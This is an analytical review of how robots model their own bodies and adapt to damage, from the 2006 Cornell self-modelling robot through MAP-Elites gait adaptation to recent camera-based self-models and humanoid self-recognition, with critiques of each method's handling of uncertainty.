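Before the robot was damaged, refitting its models after every movement made almost no difference. The gain came from choosing the movements. The success counts, 13 against 7, are the weakest evidence for this, because two methods with equal true success rates would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The average errors are much more convincing, because the gap between the methods is large compared with the scatter among runs. Even the best method failed to find the right topology in 17 of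 30 runs. The task is hard. In the earlier paper, with nine random poses and the robot's knees locked, only one run in ten got every connection right.

In the damage test, the robot lost the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. All three methods started from the same accurate model of the intact body. The non-random method's average error of 2.17 cm was about 22% of the remaining length, compared with 58% and 47% for the two random methods. The random methods' errors also varied more, by about 3 cm from run to run. A robot recovering from damage gets one attempt, so the non-random method's consistency may matter as much as its lower average error.

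The method also reduces wear on the robot. Before the robot was damaged, each run used about 262,000 simulated trials to learn as much as possible from 16 real movements, whereas a robot that learns to walk by physical trial and error needs hundreds or thousands of real movements.

### Disagreement as a guide to error

The robot cannot compare its candidate models with its true body, so it needs another sign of how wrong they are. To test whether disagreement among the candidates could be that sign, the Cornell team ranked the 30 runs with chosen movements by how much the candidates disagreed, and again by how wrong the model was. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.425, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. A correlation this strong would occur less than 2% of the time if the rankings were unrelated.

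So disagreement only weakly indicates error. With a typical relationship of this strength, the run with less disagreement will be the more accurate of two runs picked at random about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure also compares whole runs, so a robot in the middle of a single run can't use it to work out that, for example, its left leg is probably wrong by 3 cm.

The team used this relationship to choose a model for walking. It took the best model from the run whose candidates agreed most, and it started the damage test from the same model. The choice turned out well, but this procedure takes 30 runs of 16 movements each, or 480 movements in total. A robot that stops after one run makes only 16 movements but has to accept whatever model it gets.

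### Where the uncertainty stopped counting

To produce a gait, the software used only the most accurate candidate model and searched in simulation for leg movements that carried it forward. The team produced 30 gaits from one model and tried each on the real robot. The distances differed from the simulated ones, but the gaits moved the robot forward fairly consistently, while random movements did not. The team thought friction and hard-to-predict balance points caused most of the difference in distance. After the damage, the software used a new model to produce a limping gait that still moved the robot forward.

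The other 14 candidates had no influence on the walking. Suppose one gait carries the best candidate 60 cm but two close rivals only 10 cm, while another gait carries all three 45 cm. The robot would pick the first gait, although that gait averages only about 27 cm across the three candidates. Some reinforcement-learning agents avoid this problem by testing plans on an ensemble of neural networks. How much the Cornell robot lost by ignoring the other candidates depends on how similar the candidates had become by then.

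Koos and colleagues criticise the method for not guarding against gaits that work in simulation but fail on the floor, which can happen even when the self-model is accurate. They also object that the exploration is not directed at a particular task, so the robot may use movements to settle a detail of its body that does not affect how it will walk.

The damage test was also narrower than the first one. Before the damage, the candidate models could be any flat arrangement of eight limbs. Afterwards, the software kept the arrangement it had already found and changed only the sizes of the limbs. Changing sizes can represent a leg that has snapped off, but not a jammed motor. If a motor had jammed, all 15 candidates might still have converged on similar wrong lengths, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

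### An earlier robot that recovered from a dead motor

The Cornell team claimed to be the first to demonstrate a physical system that works out its own topology with little prior knowledge, then adjusts the resulting model after unexpected damage. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber disputed the work's novelty in a letter to *Science*, *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots* (Schmidhuber, 2007). A page from his website, reposted on a blog as *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Selfmodeling Pdf* (2022), credits Alexander Gloye and his colleagues in Berlin, whose robots won a RoboCup football league in 2004. Gloye later joined Schmidhuber's institute, so the page is not neutral.

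The Berlin robots drive on wheels that let them move in any direction. A camera above the field tracks them and a central computer sends them commands, with a delay of about a tenth of a second. *Learning to Drive and Simulate Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Gloye, Göktekin and colleagues, 2005) describes how the computer compensates for the delay. A neural network or linear regression takes the robot's position, orientation and commands over six recent video frames, 42 numbers in all, and predicts where the robot will be four frames later. A separate 2005 article, quoted on the reposted page, describes a test in which the team disconnected one of a robot's four motors. The computer tracked the robot as it drove for a while, relearned how it responded to commands and corrected them accordingly. The robot then drove accurately again, though somewhat more slowly than before.

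The Berlin team was earlier in showing that a physical robot could recover from damage by relearning a model of itself. The Cornell claim is narrower, and the Berlin work does not undermine it. The Berlin model is a dynamics model that predicts how the robot responds to commands, but it does not represent the robot's parts or their connections. The computer fits one model and does not choose movements to test it against rivals. Bongard and colleagues had already made a similar distinction between predicting responses and modeling the body when they discussed a wheeled robot from 1998. That robot could predict how a command would affect its sensors but could not tell its left wheel from its right, because it had no explicit model of its body. The Berlin model also runs on a computer beside the field, so it counts as a self-model only if the system includes that computer and the camera.

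### Six legs and one inertial sensor

Researchers still fit simulated bodies to tilt data. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) applies the method to a six-legged robot with three links in each leg. The only sensor used is an inertial unit on the trunk that measures roll, pitch and yaw. Software flags damage when the trunk's roll or pitch swings by more than 5 degrees within half a second and keeps doing so for two seconds.

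A genetic algorithm then searches for the body that best explains the motion. Each candidate is a list of 18 ones and zeros, one for each link, where zero means missing. A link cannot be present if the one above it is missing, so each leg has four possible states and the robot has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies. The software simulates each candidate walking for five seconds, filters the simulated and recorded angles to remove noise and differences in timing, and then adds up the differences between them.

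In 18 tests, the method identified the damaged legs correctly 16 times and took about nine and a half minutes on average. All 14 tests with two damaged legs succeeded, but only two of the four tests with one damaged leg did. In both failures, the software also reported damage to a healthy leg. It was often wrong about how many links a damaged leg had lost, partly because the researchers locked the links out of the way instead of removing them, so the real robot carried weight that the simulated one did not.

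The failures with one damaged leg show what the Cornell robot gained by choosing its movements. The six-legged robot walks by alternating between two groups of three legs, and losing one leg in a group produces much the same motion as losing two. The software only has data from this gait. Lifting a single suspect leg might distinguish the two cases, but Farghdani and colleagues avoid exploratory movements because they could damage the robot further. A search for maximum disagreement doesn't account for this reasonable concern. The Cornell team took a simpler precaution in its earlier paper by keeping the random joint angles within 30 degrees of flat.

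The algorithm returns a single best body model with no measure of confidence. Farghdani and colleagues repeated the search ten times on each test and reported the most common answer as the most probable. When two legs were missing entirely, eight of the ten searches found exactly that and two were slightly off. But these frequencies reflect the random choices inside the search, so they are a poor substitute for a posterior. On a slope with sand and rocks, all ten searches gave the same slightly wrong answer. They found one leg missing entirely and another missing only its last two links, when both legs were missing entirely.

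### A soft wrist with thirty damage models

LEAP, a damage-adaptation method by Avtges and colleagues, works on a body that has no rigid links to measure. Their robot is a soft wrist with six actuators, each a plastic lattice rolled into a cylinder that lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it. The self-model predicts the forces and torques on the wrist from its current shape, which a camera inside it observes. A cut or burn changes the lattice's stiffness, which makes these predictions wrong.

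The lattice can be cut or burned in 54 places, and Avtges and colleagues assume that an actuator stops working after more than three cuts or burns. That still leaves over 26,000 combinations of damage. One neural network compresses each combination into three numbers, the coordinates of a point. The software encodes many random combinations this way, groups the resulting points into 30 clusters and keeps the centre of each. A second network takes an actuator's shape and one of these centres and predicts the forces that an actuator with that damage would produce.

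All of this training happens before the robot is damaged. After damage, the software only has to fit the weights of the 30 predictions. For a single actuator this takes 37 seconds, including 30 seconds to collect data. Across cuts at every position on the vertical struts, refitting reduced the error by an average of 87%. On the whole wrist, adapted models had 49% less error on average than models fitted to a different state of damage. The method also works after a cut actuator is glued back together. This is useful because the stiffness of repaired actuators differed from their original stiffness by about 9%.

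Avtges and colleagues also mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface by feel. The undamaged wrist kept contact for 85% of the path. After they burned one actuator and cut another, the adapted wrist also averaged 85% over three trials, while without adaptation the arm lost the surface before the end of the path. To adapt, the robot still needs a force sensor or a known weight to supply the correct values.

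LEAP does not use the spread of its 30 predictions, and that spread would not measure its uncertainty as disagreement between models did for the Cornell robot. The Cornell candidates had all been fitted to the same data, so their disagreement showed what the data had not determined. LEAP's 30 models represent different kinds of damage, most of which the wrist does not have. Their disagreement shows how much damage would matter in a given pose, and it stays the same however much data the robot collects. To measure its remaining uncertainty, LEAP would need something like a posterior over the weights. Avtges and colleagues suggest that choosing the motions used to collect data would make adaptation faster and more accurate, which is close to what the Cornell robot did twenty years earlier.

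### The four questions

| | Cornell robot (2006) | Six-legged robot (2025) | Soft wrist (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body? | Yes, its parts and their sizes | Yes, which links remain | Yes, the forces its shape implies |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | Yes, as disagreement among 15 candidates | No | No |
| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | Yes while exploring, no while walking | No | No |
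| Does it predict its own precision? | No, though it comes close | No | No |

The Cornell robot has embodied self-precision while it explores and loses it when it starts to walk. The last question is the least clear-cut. Before each movement, the software forecasts how unreliable its predictions would be by calculating how widely they would scatter. But it uses this forecast only to choose the movement. It then gives the tilt reading the same weight as any other, whether the robot was in a steady pose or close to tipping over. To have expected precision in Limanowski and Friston's sense, the robot would also have to predict how far to trust that reading and weight it accordingly.

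## The six-legged robot that searched for a gait that still worked

The Cornell robot used its test movements to find out how its body had changed. A damaged robot could instead use them to find a way to walk, without identifying what broke. Cully, Clune and colleagues took this approach with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), published in *Nature* in 2015. The robot typically recovered about a minute after it was damaged. Its uncertainty was about how fast it could still walk with each of thousands of gaits, not about the shape of its body.

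### A map of 13,000 gaits

The robot has 18 motors, three per leg, and a depth camera, which its software uses to estimate how far it has walked. Thirty-six numbers define a gait by setting how far the joints swing and when. Each number can take 21 values, so there are 21³⁶ (about 4 × 10⁴⁷) possible gaits, very few of which are any good.

Before the robot walks, software searches for good gaits in a simulation of the intact body on flat ground. It sorts gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, that makes 5⁶ = 15,625 types, and the software keeps only the fastest gait it has found of each type. It starts with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picks a stored gait, randomly changes some of the 36 numbers that define it, simulates five seconds of walking and works out the new gait's type. It stores the new gait if it has none of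 that type or only a slower one. Cully and colleagues call this algorithm MAP-Elites and the resulting collection of gaits a behaviour-performance map.

After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. The researchers had expected to find no gait in which the feet never touch the ground. According to Loria's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, the search found one in which the robot flips onto its back and crawls on its elbows. *Robots with instincts* (Adami, 2015) described the robots as "mining the memory of their past achievements". Those achievements all took place in simulation, so the physical robot may never have used most of these gaits.

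### Choosing the next gait to test

When the robot's speed falls by more than a set amount, it starts testing gaits from the map. A Gaussian process estimates the gap between simulated and real speed. Before any test, it puts this gap at zero for every gait, so the robot's estimates are simply the speeds in the map. After some tests, the estimate for a gait x is:

μ(x) = m(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(r − s)

Here m(x) is the speed of gait x in the map, r lists the measured speeds of the tested gaits, and s lists their speeds in the map. The vector k holds the correlations between x and the tested gaits, and K holds the correlations among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. After a single test, the formula amounts to multiplying the error by the correlation and adding the result to the map's speed. Two gaits correlate strongly if their legs spend similar amounts of time on the ground.

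The robot next tests the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x), where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the estimate and κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a gait's favour. For walking, Cully and colleagues set κ to 0.05. The robot stops testing once its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed it now predicts for any gait in the map. They also set a limit of 20 tests, which took effect in only 2 of 240 runs.

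Suppose the fastest gait in the map has a predicted speed of 0.40 m/s but depends on a leg that has just broken, so the robot reaches only 0.10 m/s. Two other gaits remain. Gait A is the same as the failed gait except that one leg spends an extra quarter of the time on the ground, so the published formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between the two. Gait B uses the legs so differently that its correlation with the failed gait is practically zero.

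| | Gait A | Gait B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the map | 0.38 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Estimate after the failed test | 0.38 − 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.155 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Standard deviation, starting from 1 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Estimate + 0.05 × standard deviation | 0.188 | 0.35 |

The robot has never tried gait A, but one failure with another gait has cut gait A's estimated speed by more than half. The best measured speed, 0.10 m/s, is well below 90% of 0.30 m/s, so the robot tests gait B next. If gait B reaches 0.28 m/s, the robot stops, because no other gait has a higher estimate. Uncertainty can affect the choice of gait, although it did not here. If the map had given gait B only 0.15 m/s, gait A would have had a slightly higher estimate, but the robot would still have chosen gait B because its score with uncertainty included would have been 0.20, compared with 0.188 for gait A.

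The standard deviation in this method is a crude measure of uncertainty. It starts at the same value for every gait, however well the simulator models that kind of movement, so the robot always tests the fastest gait in the map first. It also shrinks by the same amount whether a test succeeds or fails, and the stopping rule does not use it.

With the kernel setting that Cully and colleagues chose, one test noticeably changes the estimates for about 10% of the map. Doubling the kernel's range raises this to 80%, which speeds up the search but risks rejecting good gaits along with bad ones.

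### Recovery in about a minute

Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait that alternates between two groups of three legs.

| Condition | Median speed after adaptation | Speed of the standard gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.22 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
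| One leg missing | 0.21 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.30 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

Across the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds to adapt. One run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds, although the paper's summary gives the time as less than two minutes.

The standard gait cannot adapt, so its performance shows how serious the damage was but little about how well the search worked. Cully and colleagues made a better comparison in simulation, where they removed each leg in turn and disabled parts of the method.

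| Method | Median speed after 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Random choice of gaits from the map | 0.21 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Gaussian process on the map, without its predicted speeds | 0.20 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Gaussian process on the 36 numbers, without a map | 0.04 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

Most of the benefit comes from the map. Picking gaits from it at random still gets the robot to about four fifths of the full method's speed. None of the variants removed only the bonus for uncertainty while keeping the predictions, so these experiments don't show how much the uncertainty contributed. The map also saves time after damage. For comparison, *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that restores walking in "under one hour" without a map or prior training.

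The second robot, an arm with eight joints, had to drop a ball into a bin. Its map held about 11,000 postures, one for each small square the gripper could reach. Cully and colleagues jammed joints at 45 degrees, gave them a permanent 45-degree offset, or combined the two faults, for 14 conditions with 15 runs each. In 12 conditions the gripper always came within 5 cm of the bin's centre, with a median of under 11 trials. In the other two it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures that would have worked were not in the map. Loria claims the arm "always figured out a way to perform its task", which the paper's results contradict.

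### Does the robot have a self-model?

"The robot never understands the damage", the researchers write in the Loria material. They compare it to a person who finds a way to limp on a painful knee without getting a scan. After the robot lost its middle left leg, most of the fast gaits left in its map hardly used that leg. A person could guess from the map which leg was missing, but no step of the algorithm identifies it.

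The robot arguably still models itself. Koos and colleagues, from the same group, define a self-model as a forward model of the whole body, set in a model of the environment, and count a robot's simulation of itself as one. The hexapod's map comes from such a simulation. The map itself could also count as a self-model, since it predicts what this particular robot will do and the robot corrects it by moving. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) describes a body schema as representing the body "and its action possibilities", and a map of gaits is largely a list of action possibilities. The map need not have a separate entry for each limb to qualify as a self-model. Hoffmann (2022), in *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, argues that animals' body representations are mostly implicit and that successful action is the only test of their quality.

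The first argument against counting the map as a model of the body is that it leaves too much out. In his earlier survey, Hoffmann adopts a description of the body schema as encoding the body's form, the ways its parts can be arranged, and the consequences for touch, vision and movement. The corrected map covers only one consequence, the robot's speed in one direction. Its corrections would be of little use if the damaged robot had to push a box, whereas a corrected estimate of its leg length would still help.

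The corrections may not concern the body. When the university waxed the laboratory floor, the robot's usual gait stopped working. The researchers ran the same algorithm, and a few minutes later the robot was walking again, though its body had not changed. In simulation, the method also found gaits for damaged robots on slopes of up to 10 degrees. The robot responds to a missing leg and a slippery floor in the same way, and it has no representation that distinguishes them.

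Both cases are partly right because the system contains two models. The simulation is a model of the body, but it includes no uncertainty and still has six working legs after the robot loses one. The corrected map includes uncertainty and changes with experience, but it describes behaviour. That still makes it a self-model, since a self-model can be about behaviour, but it doesn't give the robot embodied self-precision, which requires an uncertain model of a body. The method also doesn't depend on the simulation. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a robot that builds its repertoire of skills by practising in the real world and then uses the 2015 method to adapt to damage.

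### Learning without returning to the start

Trial and error is harder when each trial moves the robot to a new place. For example, a robot facing a wall should not test a gait that might carry it forwards. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016; journal version 2018), Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret let a damaged hexapod learn while it walked to a series of targets.

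Their robot has a repertoire of about 1,500 three-second actions, again generated in a simulation of the intact body. Gaussian processes correct the predicted displacement and turn of each action. This brings the method closer to a model of the body's dynamics, because a corrected displacement is useful for any target. To choose an action, a planner simulates many possible journeys, drawing each action's outcome at random from the Gaussian processes' predictions. The outcomes of an uncertain action are widely scattered, so more of them end in a collision when the robot is near an obstacle. The penalty for a collision is ten times the reward for reaching the target. Uncertainty can therefore make this robot more careful, whereas in the 2015 method it only makes the robot more likely to try a gait.

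In simulation, the damaged hexapod recovered between 52% and 80% of its original performance, measured by how many actions it needed per target. The same planner without learning recovered 38% to 68%. On a real robot missing its right middle leg, learning reduced the median number of actions per target from 28 to 13 in one arena and from 25 to 18 in another. An external motion-capture system tracked the robot's position, and the robot was given the locations of the obstacles. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues did not test their full method with the uncertainty switched off.

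### Choosing a gait to keep

A gait that does well in a short trial may fail when the robot keeps using it. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, addresses this problem with a simulated hexapod that loses a leg or the lower part of one, or has a leg lock in place. In advance, the software runs gaits on damaged simulated robots for twelve segments of 0.75 seconds and then for another three seconds. Gaussian processes learn to predict eight outcomes, including stability, late performance and energy use.

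After damage, the robot has 24 gaits to choose from and can make up to ten trials. Kim's method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each prediction, whereas Cully and colleagues add a multiple of it. If one gait has a predicted quality of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and another has 0.5 with 0.1, adding any multiple of the standard deviation favours the first. Subtracting half the standard deviation gives 0.4 and 0.45, which favours the second. Caution makes sense because the robot starts each trial in whatever position the last one left it.

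Kim scored gaits from 0 to 1 on speed, straightness, energy use and stability. Over 108 tasks, the final gait scored on average 0.106 higher than with a Gaussian-process method modelled on the 2015 one (95% interval 0.065 to 0.150), and the share of very poor final gaits was 27.8 percentage points lower. Final quality was 0.086 higher than for a robot that kept its old gait, but average quality over the whole recovery was only 0.009 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. When a leg locked, the old gait still worked fairly well, so the trials could lose more quality than they gained.

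Kim also ran a test with only the uncertainty penalty removed, which the two earlier studies had not done. Final quality fell by 0.068 (interval 0.011 to 0.136). This is direct evidence that accounting for uncertainty about its own performance can improve a robot's choices, though it comes from 27 development tasks whose conditions overlapped with the training data. The larger comparison with the 2015-style method is harder to interpret. Kim's predictors receive a description of the damage, including which leg it affects, and the other method does not, which may explain some of their advantage.

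### The four questions

None of these robots predicts how reliable its next measurement will be. The 2015 hexapod's camera software sometimes badly underestimates the distance walked, and it returns meaningless values when the robot flips over. The researchers handled flips with a hand-written rule that counts any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. The Gaussian process uses the same noise value for every trial, so a falsely low reading counts against a gait as much as an accurate low reading.

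| | Hexapod (2015) | Reset-free hexapod (2018) | Kim's simulated hexapod (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body or behaviour? | Behaviour: the speed of each gait | Mostly behaviour: where each action takes the body | Behaviour: how well each gait lasts |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | Yes, it favours untested gaits | Yes, it affects the planned route | Yes, it counts against a gait |
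| Does it predict its own precision? | No | No | No |

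## Robots that learn their shape from camera images

Unlike the robots that searched for a working gait, the Cornell robot of 2006 had an uncertain model of its own shape, but its candidate bodies were little more than stick figures. Hod Lipson, one of its designers, now runs a laboratory at Columbia University that has trained robots to model their full shape from camera images. These models are much more detailed, but each robot fits only one, so it cannot compare rival models to gauge its uncertainty the way the Cornell robot did.

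### A distance for every point in space

An arm that reaches around an obstacle has to keep its elbow clear as well as its hand. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore modelled the whole surface of an arm with four joints in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), which *Science Robotics* published in 2022. Their neural network takes the joint angles and the coordinates of any point in space, and returns a signed distance that is positive if the point is outside the body, zero if it is on the surface and negative if it is inside. The robot can use the sign to check whether its body would occupy that point in that pose.

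To collect training data, the arm moved at random while five depth cameras scanned it, four from the sides and one from above. The scans show where the surface is but give no distances for the empty space around it. The training method fills this gap with three conditions on the network's output H:

- On the scanned surface, H is 0 and rises in the direction that points straight out of the body.
- Everywhere, H changes by one centimetre per centimetre travelled in its steepest direction (|∇H| = 1).
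- Away from the surface, H is not close to 0.

Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) gives the learning time as about three hours. The preprint's figures imply a much longer time, with over 17 hours for 7,888 real poses at about 8 seconds each, and then about a day of training.

To touch a ball, the software picks points on the ball's surface and adjusts the joint angles until the network's outputs there are close to zero. It can calculate which way to turn each joint, so it finds a solution in about three seconds. To avoid an obstacle, the software uses a standard path planner to propose poses and the network to check them for collisions. It adds up the outputs at points across the obstacle and reports a collision if the total is below a small threshold. Taken literally, this rule could miss a light touch, because the total can stay above the threshold when one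 point is at zero and many others are far away. Comparing the smallest output with the threshold would be safer.

In 100 simulated tasks with a 20 cm block in the way, the planner produced 95 paths that the model classed as collision-free, and 92 of them were. The robot had no indication that the other three were riskier than the rest.

### What one percent of the workspace means

Boyuan Chen and colleagues say their model is accurate to about one percent of the workspace, the region the arm can reach. If that region were a metre across, the error would be about 1 cm. To measure how closely the predicted surface matches the scanned one, they average the distances from each point on either surface to the nearest point on the other.

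An average error can hide large local errors. If nine tenths of the surface is off by 0.5 cm and the gripper, the remaining tenth, is off by 5.5 cm, the average is still 1 cm. On the real arm, the scans used for comparison were also noisy. More importantly, the robot cannot use the average error to keep a badly modelled gripper further from a wall, because the network does not produce it. The researchers calculate it afterwards from poses they held back from training, as one number for all poses and all parts of the arm.

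### One ordinary camera

Five calibrated depth cameras are hard to install outside a laboratory. Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced them with one fixed camera taking ordinary colour images in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Software reduces each image to a silhouette by picking out the arm's colour. The network then learns to predict the silhouette from the joint angles, using 10,000 images for training and validation.

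When the arm turns on its base, a single camera can capture sides of it that were hidden before, much as if the camera had moved around a still arm. The network uses the first two joint angles to convert each pose into the corresponding virtual viewpoint.

For each point in space, the network outputs a density, meant to show whether the body is there, and a visibility, meant to show whether the camera can see it. To predict a pixel, the software follows the camera's line of sight through that pixel, multiplies density by visibility at each sampled point and adds up the results:

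pixel = σ₁α₁ + σ₂α₂ + … + σₘαₘ

Here σ is density, α is visibility and m is the number of points. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. For planning, any point with a density above zero counts as part of the body.

### A walking robot with a camera facing the ground

Hu, Chen and Lipson (2025), in *Egocentric visual self-modeling for autonomous robot dynamics prediction and adaptation*, built a dynamics model instead. Their four-legged robot has 12 joints and a camera angled towards the ground. The model takes five camera frames covering about 83 milliseconds, along with the previous and next joint commands, and predicts how far the body will move along and turn about each of three axes. The robot tests up to 100 possible commands in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

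In simulation on a rug-like floor, the model's mean error for walking forward was 0.0019, compared with 0.0024 for a model that used an inertial sensor and 0.0031 for one that had only the commands. The standard deviation of the first model's error was 0.0023, larger than the mean, so some predictions were evidently much worse than others. But the six numbers in each prediction come with no estimate of their reliability. Choosing the command with the best of 100 predictions makes this problem worse, because the model has often overestimated that command's result.

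### Three damage tests

All three models reveal damage through prediction error.

| | Full-body model | Single-camera model | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the body | A disconnected motor, or a stick added to the hand | A bent link | The end of one leg cut in half |
| Sign of the change | The scan no longer fits the predicted shape | The image no longer fits the predicted silhouette | The measured movement no longer fits the predicted one |
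| New data for retraining | 50 scans | 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images | 7,000 steps, in about 30 minutes |
| Evidence of recovery | Predictions fit the altered arm | Error in the predicted images fell | Prediction error fell and the robot walked forward again |

The full-body model has the most careful test for damage. The software compares the current error with the error it recorded in the same pose before the damage, so a pose that the model always predicted badly does not cause a false alarm.

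The software then looks for the cause by searching for the joint angles that best explain the new scan and comparing them with the commanded ones. When the motor was disconnected, the search kept returning about 90 degrees for that joint, whatever the command. When the researchers attached the stick, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the software diagnosed a change in the arm's shape. It takes several scans to show that a joint is stuck, because a single scan can show only that the joint is at the wrong angle, though Boyuan Chen and colleagues say that one scan is enough for detection and diagnosis. The diagnosis covers only these two kinds of change, one at a time. Retraining after the diagnosis took about eight minutes.

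The walking robot veered to the right after the researchers replaced its right hind leg with a damaged one. A second network, trained to measure past movement from the camera images, provided the measurements that were compared with the robot's predictions and later used to retrain its model. The robot therefore relies on this network remaining accurate after the damage. If an impact had also tilted the camera, the robot could have learned a wrong model of its movement even as its prediction error fell.

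These tests show little about how much performance the robots regained. The tests of the two arms measure how well the model fits the altered body, but not how well the arms reached before and after. Hu, Chen and Lipson document the restored walk in photographs and video but do not report how much of its speed the robot regained.

### Where confidence might be hidden

A signed distance alone does not measure confidence. A point far outside the predicted surface is unlikely to be inside the real arm, but the probability also depends on the model's error, which the network does not output. Suppose the network outputs a distance of 2 cm for a table edge, and its errors follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is 1 cm, there is about a 2% chance that the arm overlaps the edge. If it is 4 cm, the chance is about 31%.

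Density in the single-camera model is no better as an estimate of the probability that the arm is at a given point. The training images constrain only the sum of density times visibility. A pixel value of 1 could come from one fully visible point with a density of 1, or from five with a density of 0.2 each, so a density of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance that the arm is there. The rule that any density above zero counts as body also discards differences in density.

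A network could instead be trained to output the probability that the body occupies each point. Along a line leaving the forearm, this probability might fall from 0.99 just inside the surface to 0.5 at the surface and 0.01 just outside. Coarse pixels, slack in the joints (a source of aleatoric uncertainty) and a network that can only change its output gradually all widen this blurred edge. Lack of data may widen it too, but the network can also produce a sharp edge in the wrong place. One way to check the probabilities is to collect all the points with a value of 0.5 and see whether the body occupies half of them.

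Once trained, each of these networks gives the same output for the same input. If damage bends a link, the arm model still predicts the arm's old shape in every pose until someone retrains it. The prediction error rises, but the predicted edge stays as sharp as before, so the model appears just as confident. Training several networks on the same images would give these robots a measure of uncertainty like the Cornell robot's, though it could be wrong.

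The 2022 model's network gives only one answer for each point and pose, so the "gently flickering cloud" that Lipson described around the robot in its first pictures does not represent uncertainty about the body. Hu, Chen and Lipson suggest adding a "confidence estimation mechanism" in future work to help with moving ground, blocked views and rapid changes in light. The lack of one affects safety as well as accuracy, since a planner will use a retrained body model whether or not it is right. Nguyen and colleagues find that existing safeguards for humanoids that update themselves largely do not cover changes to the body model.

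### Blurred and noisy images

Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, tested the single-camera method on degraded images. They repeated the original experiment and built a similar arm with 3D-printed parts. They then added blur, random black and white pixels, or Gaussian noise, which slightly alters every pixel, to the images.

Each kind of noise raised the error in the predicted shape to three to five times its normal level. After filtering, the original method's error returned to 0.0061 to 0.0064, close to its level with clean images, which suggests that its error with noise was very roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Reusing the training example with the most similar joint angles gave an error of 0.010, and picking a training example at random gave 0.028. With noisy enough images, the learned model could therefore do worse than reusing the most similar training example.

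The colour-based silhouette was also inaccurate against busy backgrounds. Against colourful leaves, its overlap with the arm's true outline scored only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, while a network trained to recognise the robot scored 0.71. In an ordinary laboratory scene, the silhouette scored 0.25 and the network 0.67.

The single-camera method has no precision weighting, so noisy pixels influence learning as much as clean ones. Rezvani and colleagues instead clean the images with a filter suited to each kind of noise. For Gaussian noise, they add a classifier that scores how well each pixel fits its surroundings. These scores represent uncertainty about the image, but they are used only to clean it. The self-model receives the cleaned image without any information about how uncertain it was.

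A robot that detects damage only by the size of the error might also mistake dust on the camera lens for a bent link and retrain its body model on dusty images.

### A humanoid that finds its own body

In the Columbia experiments, the researchers separated the arm from the rest of the scene by cropping the scans to a fixed region or filtering for the arm's colour. A robot that shares a room with people or other robots has to work out for itself which object in view is its own body. *DIJE* (2025) describes earlier methods that check whether visible motion coincides with the movement of the robot's joints. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) notes that other researchers have used active inference for self-recognition in a mirror.

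Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, used a humanoid with 29 joints and a fixed camera elsewhere in the room. The robot receives its joint readings and the outlines of two bodies, and has to pick its own outline. Nobody labels the correct outline during training. One outline in the current image must match the current joint readings, whereas outlines from another moment probably will not. The network learns to give high similarity scores to joint readings and images from the same moment, and low scores to mismatched pairs. To score the pairs well, it has to find the outline that changes with the joints.

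The network chose correctly in 99.69% of test images with a human and 99.50% of simulated images with an identical robot. Because the two robots looked the same, it must have used posture to tell them apart. General models that take images and text as input did much worse. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 43% with the human and 62% with the other robot (guessing would give 50%). These models had not been trained on this robot, so the comparison mainly shows that the task has to be learned.

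The robot then used the outlines it had chosen to learn a 3D model of its body. With this model, its hand came within 10 cm of a small lamp, close enough to switch it on, in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to reach through a round hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts.

Yurun Chen and colleagues describe the 3D model's output as the probability that a point belongs to the robot's body. To test how much the model depends on correct self-recognition, they swapped some of the outlines. The overlap between the predicted and true body fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when 90% of the outlines were correct, to 0.52 when 60% were correct, and to 0.11 when 50% were correct. Even mild corruption produced "ghost occupancy", in which the model placed faint traces of the robot's body around the other body.

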